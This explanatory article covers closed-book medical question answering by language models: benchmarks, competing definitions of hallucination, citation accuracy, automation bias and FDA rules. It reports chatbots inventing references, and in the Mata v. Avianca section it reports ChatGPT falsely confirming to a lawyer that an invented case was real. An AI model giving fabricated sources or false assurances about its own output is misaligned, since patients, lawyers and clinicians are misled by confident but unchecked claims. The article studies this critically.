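# Closed-book question answering with language models in medicine and other high-stakes fields

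## What closed-book answering means

In closed-book question answering, a language model answers a question from what it learned in training, without consulting any documents. The name comes from closed-book exams, in which students must answer from memory. A chatbot does the same when it answers a medical question without searching. It relies on its parametric knowledge, which is the information it can reproduce because training stored it in the model's numerical settings.

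A typical medical question of this kind is when a woman at average risk of breast cancer should begin screening mammography. The *Clinician Summary* from the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel on preventive care that is independent of the government, recommends a mammogram every two years from 40 to 74. The American College of Physicians' *New guidance from ACP says all average-risk females aged 50-74 should undergo* (2026) recommends starting routine screening at 50 and advises women aged 40 to 49 to discuss the benefits and harms with a doctor. Some health groups prefer 45, according to the Associated Press article *When should you get a mammogram?* (Neergaard, 2026). The College's definition of average risk excludes women with a history of breast cancer or a high-risk breast lesion, a mutation such as BRCA1 or BRCA2, another familial breast cancer syndrome, or high-dose radiation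 to the chest at a young age. Because recommendations differ, a good answer gives an age and names the body that recommends it, and a closed-book model has to produce both from its parameters.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and calculates how probable each possible next word is. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for". The model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15, and other words smaller values.

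These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that the program uses to calculate probabilities from input text. Developers set the parameters mainly through pre-training, in which they have the model predict each word in a vast body of text from the words before it and adjust the parameters to make the actual word slightly more probable. The model learns some facts this way, without anyone entering them individually, because parameters that favour "Virginia Woolf" at the right spot make it easier to predict a sentence that names the author of *A Room of One's Own*. A later stage, instruction tuning, continues the training on questions and instructions paired with suitable responses, so that the model answers a question instead of, say, adding more questions to it.

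When someone later uses the model, its parameters stay fixed, but the context changes. The context is the text the model uses to answer: the question, any instructions from the developer, and any patient details or documents. The model computes probabilities for the next word, selects a word, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. A model might assign a high probability to "Charles" and, once that word is in the context, to "Darwin".

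The mammography question works the same way. Suppose the model has written "Women at average risk should begin screening at age". A number should come next, and 40, 45 and 50 are all plausible because all three appear in writing about screening. The procedure has no step for looking up the number.

### Where the term comes from

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) defined and named closed-book question answering in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* At the time, most question answering took one of two forms. In reading comprehension, the system receives a passage that contains the answer and must find or restate it. In open-domain question answering, the system receives only the question but may search a large collection, such as Wikipedia. Roberts and colleagues used open-domain questions but did not let the model search a collection.

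Roberts and colleagues used T5, a model that Google had pre-trained slightly differently from the way described above, by deleting stretches of text from documents and training the model to fill the gaps. They then fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, here questions paired with answers. The questions came from three public collections. Natural Questions and WebQuestions draw on web searches, and TriviaQA draws on quiz leagues. Each collection supplies documents with many of its questions, but the researchers used only the questions and answers. At test time, T5 received a question and wrote an answer.

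They tested four sizes, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters. They also tried extra pre-training on Wikipedia sentences with a name or date removed, which focused the model on the kind of facts that quiz questions test. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the reference answer, both for these models and for Karpukhin and colleagues' system, the strongest one with search in the comparison.

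| System | Could it search? | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA (development set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 220 million parameters | No | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | No | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
| T5.1.1, similar size, extra pre-training on names and dates | No | 35.2 | 42.8 | 51.9 |
| Karpukhin and colleagues | Yes | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 |

Larger models did better on every collection, and the best one did almost as well as systems that could look things up, which was a surprise in 2020. The figures are now out of date. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model, has 1.6 trillion parameters.

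Two later checks gave reasons to adjust the scores in opposite directions. Roberts and colleagues read through 150 Natural Questions answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, and judged only 62% of them to be real errors. Of the rest, twenty differed from the reference only in phrasing, another twenty were correct but missing from the reference list, and seventeen belonged to questions with no definite answer without a date or a specific article for context. Correcting for this raised the estimated score to 57.8. In *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) fine-tuned a similar model, BART, on the same three collections, again with no documents at test time. Of its 609 correct answers on WebQuestions, 604 had also appeared as answers in the fine-tuning examples. On a collection with little such overlap,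 BART's accuracy fell to 1.5%. Some of the early success therefore probably came from the fine-tuning examples rather than from pretraining.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of obscure facts, still uses this definition and gives the model only the question, without sources or external tools.

### The difference in symbols

One can write the closed-book setting as a conditional probability:

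P(a | q; θ)

Here P stands for probability, a for the answer, q for the question and θ (theta) for the model's parameters. The vertical bar means "given". The whole expression is the probability that the model produces answer a when its context holds question q. Since an answer is a string of words a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, this probability is a product of the word-by-word steps:

P(a | q; θ) = P(a₁ | q; θ) × P(a₂ | q, a₁; θ) × P(a₃ | q, a₁, a₂; θ) × …

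With documents in the context the expression gains one term:

P(a | q, d; θ)

The symbol d stands for the documents. In reading comprehension, a person chooses d in advance, while in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds d and places it in the context before the model answers. The parameters θ are the same in both expressions, but the model can give different answers with and without d, so a test of one setting does not measure performance in the other.

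A language model can answer much more accurately with a document in its context, even if it was already trained on that document. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a family of small language models, on questions with and without a passage from the models' pre-training text that contained the answer. Every version was much more accurate with the passage, and the smaller versions gained most.

### Writing an answer and picking one

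Much of the evidence on models' medical knowledge comes from multiple-choice exams. A model given a question and four options, with no documents, is still answering closed-book, but choosing an option is easier than writing out the answer.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) state the reason formally in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Let A be the set of all correct answers to a question. A model that writes freely has to produce a member of A from among all possible texts. When the question comes with options, the context already contains one member of A and a few wrong answers, so the model only has to tell them apart. It can do this by recognising the right answer or by ruling out the others. For example, a model offered 25, 40, 65 and 80 as starting ages for mammography could pick 40 from a loose association between screening and middle age,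 without being able to produce any organisation's guideline. The list would also omit 50, the age a major medical society recommends.

The options alone can even reveal the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose the correct option without seeing the question or any document. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used collection that includes medical licensing questions, compared with 25% for guessing. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. These results show that the options contain clues, but not that models use them when they also see the question.

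In medicine, the difference between the formats is large. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve current models 2,576 medical exam questions, once with the answer options and once without, and supplied no documents either time. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Another model graded the free-text answers against the answer key, and an independent medical expert agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts checked. The options also revealed a lot about the questions. From the options alone, the strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the hidden questions, whether by remembering the exam or by inferring the question from distinctive options.

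Missing knowledge may not explain all of that drop. Some exam questions have no single answer without the options, so Chandak and colleagues recommend filtering or rewriting them first, but Nananukul and Kejriwal used the full set. Options also help chatbots that can look things up. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots that could retrieve news, and on 150 questions their accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 70% without. Still, someone who asks a chatbot about mammography doesn't supply four options, so the free-text figure is closer to the accuracy she will get.

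### Borderline cases

Many chatbots can search the web but do so only for some questions. If such a chatbot answers the mammography question without searching, the answer is closed-book, because no retrieved text entered the context. The term therefore applies to individual answers rather than to the chatbot as a whole. Earlier searches also matter. If the chatbot fetched a guideline two questions ago and the text is still in the context, the next answer is not closed-book. A chatbot's text doesn't reliably show whether it searched. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, switched search off and found that the models' written reasoning often still contained plans to search. A study of chatbots has to record whether a search took place, or readers can't tell which setting its results describe.

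A prompt may include a patient's notes but no medical source. Test designers generally treat such notes as part of the question. *MediQAl* (2025), a French medical test, lists an optional clinical scenario beside the question, and the closed-book prompt in *GACC-Bench* (2026) tells the model to use its existing knowledge and the information in the question. This seems right, because the notes don't supply the medical knowledge needed to answer. Notes showing that a woman is 43 and has no BRCA mutation help to establish that she is at average risk of breast cancer, but the screening guideline still has to come from the model's parameters. Other questions about the same notes test reading comprehension rather than closed-book answering, such as when she had her last mammogram or what screening her doctor recommended in the file.

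Fine-tuning a model on medical textbooks leaves it closed-book. The training changes θ, but the model cannot consult the books when it answers. In *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) searched Wikipedia for pages related to a set of biomedical exam questions, trained a small T5 on those pages, and then had it write answers without access to them. The answers still came from the parameters alone, because the search took place before training. The model's score rose from 3.7% to 11.0%, which is still low. Wang and colleagues gained even less from the same idea. Training BART on all the relevant passages raised its accuracy from 1.5% to 1.8%. Both models are tiny by present standards, but among the twelve models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested, the two with medical specialisation lost the most accuracy when the answer options were removed,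 40.0 and 37.6 percentage points.

Current models often write a long passage of reasoning, r, before they answer. The final answer then has the probability P(a | q, r; θ). This has the same form as the expression with documents, but r came from the same parameters as the answer rather than an outside source, so the answer is still closed-book. Reasoning does change how much a model can recall. Gekhman and colleagues gave three models short factual questions with reasoning switched on or off, and the models found more correct answers with it on, even though most of the questions needed no working out. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the repeated phrase "Let me think", its first-try accuracy on one set of questions still rose to 26.2%, from 20.6% without reasoning. More of the benefit came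 from related facts that the model wrote down, which made the right answer more probable. But reasoning that contained an invented fact led to a wrong final answer more often. For example, if a model begins by writing that every American medical body recommends mammograms from 50, that claim stays in its context, and its advice is likely to agree with it.

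## The difference between an unsupported answer and a wrong one

Suppose a chatbot with search switched off tells a 42-year-old woman at average risk of breast cancer that the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. This is true, but she can't tell that from the answer, because the chatbot could have written "from 50 to 74" just as fluently. An answer can be right and still give its reader no way to confirm it. Research on medical "hallucination" often treats unsupported answers and wrong ones as the same problem.

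### Support, correctness and faithfulness

A claim has support if an identifiable source states or implies it and a reader can check that source. It is factually correct if it agrees with the facts, whether or not anyone gives a source. It is faithful if it agrees with the documents supplied to the model, whether or not those documents are right. Crossing support with correctness gives four kinds of answer:

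| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | "The Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from 40 to 74", with a link to its current summary | The same sentence with no source, or with a reference to an article that doesn't exist |
| **Wrong** | "The Task Force recommends starting routine screening at 50", with a link to its 2016 recommendation | "The Task Force recommends yearly mammograms from 30", with no source |

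In 2016, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended that women start routine mammograms at 50, and in 2024 it lowered the age to 40. An answer of 50 is now wrong, even though the 2016 document supports it. A reader can find the error by checking that document's date and comparing it with newer recommendations. If the answer is 30, she has no source document to compare with newer ones.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with correctness, and Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define the difference exactly. Let R be a reference text, a an answer and c any claim in the answer. R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. There are then two ways to label an answer as hallucinated:

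By faithfulness: a contains some claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.

By factual correctness: a contains some claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c holds, or which is specific and false.

Suppose the reference is "The Task Force recommends screening from 40 to 74", and the answer adds "every two years". The addition is true but isn't in the reference. The answer is a hallucination under the faithfulness rule but acceptable under the correctness rule.

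The difference matters in practice because researchers often have one model grade another. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, then had seven models grade the same answers. When the instructions described faithfulness, the models tended to mark correct answers as hallucinated. Rewriting the instructions to describe factual correctness brought most of the models' grades closer to the human labels.

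A correct answer can contradict the document supplied to the model. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, gives the example of a passage that states that water has a smell. A model that writes "water is odorless" is correct but unfaithful to the passage. In closed-book answering, the model receives no documents, so an answer can be unfaithful only to the question and any patient details that come with it.

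### What medical researchers count as hallucination

Researchers don't agree on a definition of hallucination, partly because the word's meaning has changed over time. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* describes the published definitions as inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything the source document didn't support, even if it was true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, many writers used the word for false statements in general. The widely used *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) kept the older meaning. It treats hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness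 and distinguishes faithfulness from factuality.

Medical papers have adopted both meanings of hallucination. Some focus mainly on falsehood. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, which is about systems that retrieve documents, defines hallucinations as statements that are factually incorrect and contradict established knowledge. *CuraView* (2026), on hospital discharge summaries, adds statements that contradict the source documents. In *MHB*, a test built on medical dialogues and case reports, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) include both fabricated and incorrect information, and their list of types includes invented sources and outdated treatments.

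Other definitions include some true statements. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) includes output "unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence" when it could change a clinical decision. *Do No Harm?* (2026), on medical chatbots that anyone can use on the web, groups unverifiable content with false and outdated content. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) uses an even stricter scoring rule, under which a model's response based on a clinical text passes only if every relevant claim is both grounded in that text and medically sound.

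*HalluLens* (2025), a general test, compares a model's output with the user's input and the training data instead of with real-world facts. By this standard, an outdated answer that agrees with the training data is a factual error but not a hallucination.

Applied to the four kinds of answer, the definitions give these results. A correct and supported answer passes under all of them.

| Definition | Correct but unsupported | Wrong but supported | Wrong and unsupported |
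|---|---|---|---|
| *Atomic Fact-Checking* | Passes | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| *CuraView* | Passes, unless it contradicts a supplied document | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Lu and colleagues | Hallucination only if something in it, such as a source, is invented | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models* | Hallucination only if authoritative evidence is lacking and a decision could change | Hallucination, if a decision could change | Hallucination, if a decision could change |
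| *Do No Harm?* | Hallucination if nobody can verify it | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| *Why Chain of Thought Fails* | Hallucination if the clinical text doesn't support it | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| *HalluLens* | Passes if it agrees with the training data | Passes if it agrees with the training data | Hallucination if it conflicts with the training data |

"Unsupported" has two meanings in these definitions. It can mean that no good evidence for the claim exists anywhere, or that the answer (or the patient's record) doesn't contain any. The correct mammography answer without a source is unsupported only in the second sense, since the Task Force has published its recommendation. Few of these definitions would count it as a hallucination, so even a chatbot with a hallucination rate of zero could leave its users with no sources to check. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report*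 (2026) at least separates some of these problems. Its eight categories include one for wrong medical knowledge, one for fabricated or misattributed evidence, and one for claims that go beyond the available evidence.

The choice of definition can change a measured hallucination rate several-fold. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a study from the company Augnito, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a model write clinical notes from 100 consultation transcripts. A grading model that rejected everything the transcript didn't state explicitly put the mean hallucination rate at 35.2%. A second version, which accepted reasonable medical inferences and could consult medical terminology, put it at 9.1% for the same notes, and human annotators put it at 10.4%. One type of disputed statement was a working diagnosis of peptic ulcer in a patient who had burning stomach pain and took antacids,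 when nobody had said "ulcer". Augnito has an interest in the lower figure, but the human annotators' result is close to it.

Rates from different medical studies are therefore hard to compare and even harder to average. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, didn't pool the sources' results, partly because their definitions differed.

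### Why a remembered reference is one more claim

*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* found that models often gave patients no references unless someone asked for them. Asking for a reference doesn't ensure that the answer is supported, because a closed-book model writes the reference as it writes the rest of the answer, one probable word after another. Medical references follow regular patterns of surnames, journal names, years and page ranges, so a model can produce a realistic reference to an article that doesn't exist. Even if the article is real, the model hasn't opened it to write the answer. The reference therefore adds two claims to the original one: that the publication exists, and that it says what the answer says.

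A reference from memory can still be useful as a lead. If the woman finds the Task Force's summary and reads the recommendation there, she has support for the claim, though it comes from her own search. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds the question of whether the source is adequate for her purpose. A real article about women with a BRCA mutation may support a sentence about early screening but not apply to a woman at average risk.

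Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, measured how often the medical references that chatbots give from memory are real. In March 2026 they turned off search in the ordinary paid web versions of three chatbots and asked each for ten recent references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. The prompt told the models not to invent anything. Two specialists looked up all 300 references without knowing which model had produced each one. They found errors in 55.0%, and 28.3% matched no existing publication.

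| Model (search off) | Any error in the reference | Invented outright |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |

The right-hand column is the more serious one, because "any error" includes a mistyped page number. Models are also more likely to invent material when asked for exactly ten recent references on a narrow topic than when asked about one famous trial. All three models are now behind the best available, but the size of the gap between them shows that users can't carry over their experience with one chatbot to another.

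The appearance of a reference was only a weak guide to whether it was invented. Of the invented references, 54.1% had no identifying number that a reader could look up, compared with 26.0% of the rest. Three invented references had a number that worked.

A chatbot that can search the web can still invent references. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026), Bernstein, Bol and colleagues turned 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines into questions, and five people put each one to ChatGPT. It could search the web, but the researchers didn't record when it did. Of its 2,736 references, 7.13% were invented and 49.34% were accurate in every detail. Only 28 of the 350 answers had a fully accurate reference list. Some titles combined those of two similar studies, and some identifying numbers were wrong by a digit or so. One might expect such errors from a system that reconstructs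 references from patterns, but the study didn't test the cause. Search may partly explain why the rate of invention was lower than in neurocritical care, but the models, topics and prompts also differed. In an earlier test, *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, librarians could confirm that 60 of 162 references from a chat tool based on GPT-4 existed. The prompt hadn't asked for references, and the report doesn't make clear whether the tool could search.

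All these studies checked whether references were real and accurate, but their figures don't show how many of the real articles supported the claims. This is why Bernstein and colleagues call their 49.34% an upper bound on reliability.

### SourceCheckup

In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sources a model cites support its answers. Their system, SourceCheckup, asks a model a medical question and requests sources with the answer. It then splits the answer into separate statements, downloads the linked pages, and has another model judge whether any of the sources supports each statement. When doctors judged a sample of the same statement-source pairs, their consensus agreed with the system about 88% of the time.

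Wu and colleagues ran seven models on 800 questions, including questions based on Mayo Clinic pages and on posts to a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. This produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. The models without web access had to write links from memory, and only about 40% to 70% of their links worked. Between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by the sources they cited. With web search, GPT-4o almost always gave working links, yet about 30% of its statements had no support in the linked pages, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement.

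GPT-4o is an old model by now, but newer ones still make some claims without fully supporting them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave fourteen models relevant sections of four heart and diabetes guidelines, asked 222 clinical questions, and told the models to back each claim with an exact quotation. The best model, GPT-5 mini, fully backed 78.3% of its claims. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotation covered the whole claim in only 37.1% of cases.

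Few of those remaining claims were baseless. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full backing rose to 85.1%. Most of the claims that had failed were in the guidelines, but the model had quoted too little to show it. A reader without the guideline open can't tell this harmless failure from an invented claim. SourceCheckup's figures require the same caution, because a statement that its cited page doesn't support may still be true and supported by another page.

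Naming the evidence may also be harder for models than knowing the rule. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave ten systems 319 multiple-choice questions on Chinese-language guideline material, and each got at least 311 right. On 365 laboratory reports from real patients, the same systems earned on average 16.5% of the points for stating the applicable rule and naming a source for it. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory reports came without a stated problem, so the systems first had to spot what was wrong. The ten also included OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature.

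*Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a test of AI research agents that search the web, warns that valid, relevant-looking links may lead users to trust claims that are wrong.

### The same problem in court

The difference between real and invented sources is clearer in law, where a cited case either exists or doesn't. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The version they used couldn't search. One of the lawyers had asked whether a case was real, and ChatGPT answered yes. When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they handed in texts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

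In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) measured how common such errors were by asking models direct questions, such as who wrote the opinion, about randomly chosen US federal cases. The models could not search. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time. Both models are long out of date, and obscure cases are hard to remember, so these rates are a poor guide to how a current model would answer questions about a landmark case.

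Legal publishers then sold research tools that retrieve real cases before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Like the table of mammography answers, their definition separates correctness from support. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, and classed a correct answer with no citation as incomplete. Retrieval mostly eliminated invented cases, but the tools still cited real cases that didn't support their answers, which a lawyer can discover only by reading the case.

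Errors of both types keep reaching the courts. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on AI-invented material, including false quotations. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025 and was growing by several a day, so the total must be much higher now. The database includes only cases that somebody noticed. Opposing lawyers and judges have a reason to look for mistakes in court filings, but nobody is paid to check an invented reference that a chatbot gives a patient at home.

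### The comparison with a doctor's memory

One objection is that doctors answer from memory too. A patient who asks her doctor when to start mammograms usually gets an age without a reference, and acts on it. If that is reasonable, it seems inconsistent to fault a model for not giving a source.

The argument depends on three premises: that doctors often answer without a source, that patients can reasonably rely on such answers, and that a model's closed-book answer resembles a doctor's in the ways that make this reliance reasonable.

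Doctors often answer without a source. *Clinical Questions Raised by Clinicians at the Point of Care* (Del Fiol, Workman and Gorman, 2014) combined studies of clinicians at work. Clinicians had about one question for every two patients, tried to answer about half of these questions, and found answers to 78% of the ones they pursued. Some statements in clinical guidelines also lack support. In *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the US National Library of Medicine and elsewhere ran an automated checker over recent guidelines and flagged statements whose cited articles didn't appear to support them. They checked 100 of the flagged statements by hand and confirmed that a significant proportion were real errors, many of them about the effects of treatments.

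Accountability gives patients one reason to rely on a doctor's answer without seeing a source. A regulator can withdraw the doctor's licence, the doctor can be liable for careless advice, and the patient can usually go back to the doctor if something goes wrong. This doesn't make a given answer true, but it gives the doctor a reason to be careful. A company that runs a chatbot can also face lawsuits, but no identifiable person has considered the patient's case and taken responsibility for the answer.

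The argument is weakest where it treats doctors and models as similar, but one common reply, that doctors know their limits, is not very good. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (Meyer, Payne and colleagues, 2013), 118 doctors diagnosed two easier and two harder cases. Their accuracy was 55.3% on the easier cases and 5.8% on the harder ones, but their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. Showing that doctors know their limits better than models do would require a measurement that compares the two.

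A doctor who isn't sure whether the starting age is 40 or 50 can check the guideline before answering, or when the patient asks where the number comes from. A model with search off can't do either. Switching search on would let it check, but the answer would then no longer be closed-book.

A doctor's answer from memory is also unsupported, but it isn't worthless, so a lack of support alone doesn't make a model's answer worthless. If a model is right often enough about some type of question, it may be sensible to rely on it for low-stakes questions of that type. That reliance is then based on the model's measured accuracy, which the reader has to know from a source other than the answer.

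### Who can check an answer

If an answer has no source, a reader can check it only against what she already knows. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of research on medical reasoning, notes that this makes verification difficult even for clinicians. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said they check answers by using their own knowledge and gut feeling, rereading the text, asking the model further questions, or following its references. Knowledge and gut feeling work best where the doctor least needs help. Asking a closed-book model further questions only produces more text without a source, as the lawyer in *Mata* found, so someone has to open the references.

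Experiments with deliberately wrong advice suggest that clinicians miss many errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the doctors given correct recommendations. All 44 had taken a course on using AI, which included evaluating its output critically, and could consult their usual references. The trial was small and used written cases instead of patients.

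Experience helps people catch wrong answers, but even experienced people miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time and the most experienced 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. The radiologists could check every suggestion against the image, but often didn't do so effectively.

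An explanation isn't a substitute for checking either. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed 457 clinicians short cases with predictions from image-reading models, some of them systematically biased. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still dropped by 9.1 points. Neither this system nor the one for mammograms was a language model, so the studies are evidence more about clinicians' habits than about chatbots. They do suggest that busy people will use a source only if it is quick to read and clearly tied to the claim.

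US law already has a similar test. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that gives recommendations to health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that its purpose includes enabling the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its 2022 guidance on how it applies this condition, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, with a revised version. The FDA recommends providing a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing, along with the patient information used for a recommendation. It is wary of software for urgent decisions because the professional may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

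A closed-book answer seems unlikely to pass this test. A professional could read a good description of how developers trained the model and still not know why it wrote 40 instead of 50. A system that displays the relevant sentence of the guideline comes much closer to what the law describes, provided that the sentence covers the whole claim. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it often didn't. Software that fails the test loses this exemption but isn't illegal for that reason. If its intended use makes it a medical device, the FDA's rules for devices apply.

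The exemption also covers only software intended for health professionals. It does not cover a general chatbot that a patient asks about mammograms, and the patient is usually less able than her doctor to judge the basis of the answer.

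## Why models lack some facts and guess anyway

In May 2025, researchers asked three language models, none of which searched the web, for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT dated the dissertation to 2002, DeepSeek to 2005 at Harvard, and Llama to 2007 at MIT. Kalai finished it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

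A model can get a fact wrong because training didn't store it in the parameters, because the question doesn't elicit a fact that is stored, or because the training text was wrong. A bigger model or more text may help with the first problem, a better way of asking with the second, and cleaner text with the third. Developers can't tell which remedy to try from a test that only counts right and wrong answers.

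### How training stores a fact

When a training document states that a named drug's usual dose is 40 mg, pre-training makes the model slightly more likely to predict "40" after the words that precede it. One adjustment has little effect, but if many documents state the dose in different wordings, the adjustments add up to a link between the drug's name and the number. When a later question about the dose includes the drug's name, this link makes "40" the likely next word.

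Much of the research summarised by Li (2026) in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* suggests that models store these links in their feed-forward layers, which are blocks of parameters that process each word position separately. These layers work like a lookup table in which a pattern, such as a drug's name, retrieves a value that makes certain next words more likely. Models can also store facts elsewhere. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models without feed-forward layers and found that, with enough repetition, they stored nearly as many facts per parameter as models that had them.

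A model's ability to recall facts depends heavily on seeing names in its training text. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained pairs of small models on the same text, except that one model in each pair saw placeholders such as PERSON184 instead of the names of people, places and events. The replacement left numbers and dates in place and missed roughly a tenth of the names. The model trained on placeholders still lost almost all its closed-book recall, although it answered questions about a supplied passage slightly better than the other model.

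### How many facts fit

Researchers measure storage in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no choice. Li gives the example of a founding year. If about 500 years are plausible, picking the right one takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512. A dose with 500 plausible values would also take about 9 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people, wrote biographies with random birth dates, universities and employers, and trained models on nothing else. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of biographies and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026)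 reports 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels. The number of bits per parameter evidently depends on the model and the data, but in all of these experiments storage grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters could hold over 200 times as much. Lack of space is therefore an unlikely reason when a leading model fails to give a drug dose that is in every textbook.

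Real training text is much messier than those biographies, which makes rare facts especially hard to store. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven of every eight training tokens junk, the capacity for useful facts fell twentyfold if each fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if it appeared 1,000 times. Marking the start of useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. Compression can also reduce the number of facts a model can store. Storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but storing it in 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A heavily compressed model that a hospital runs on its own computers may therefore hold fewer facts than the original.

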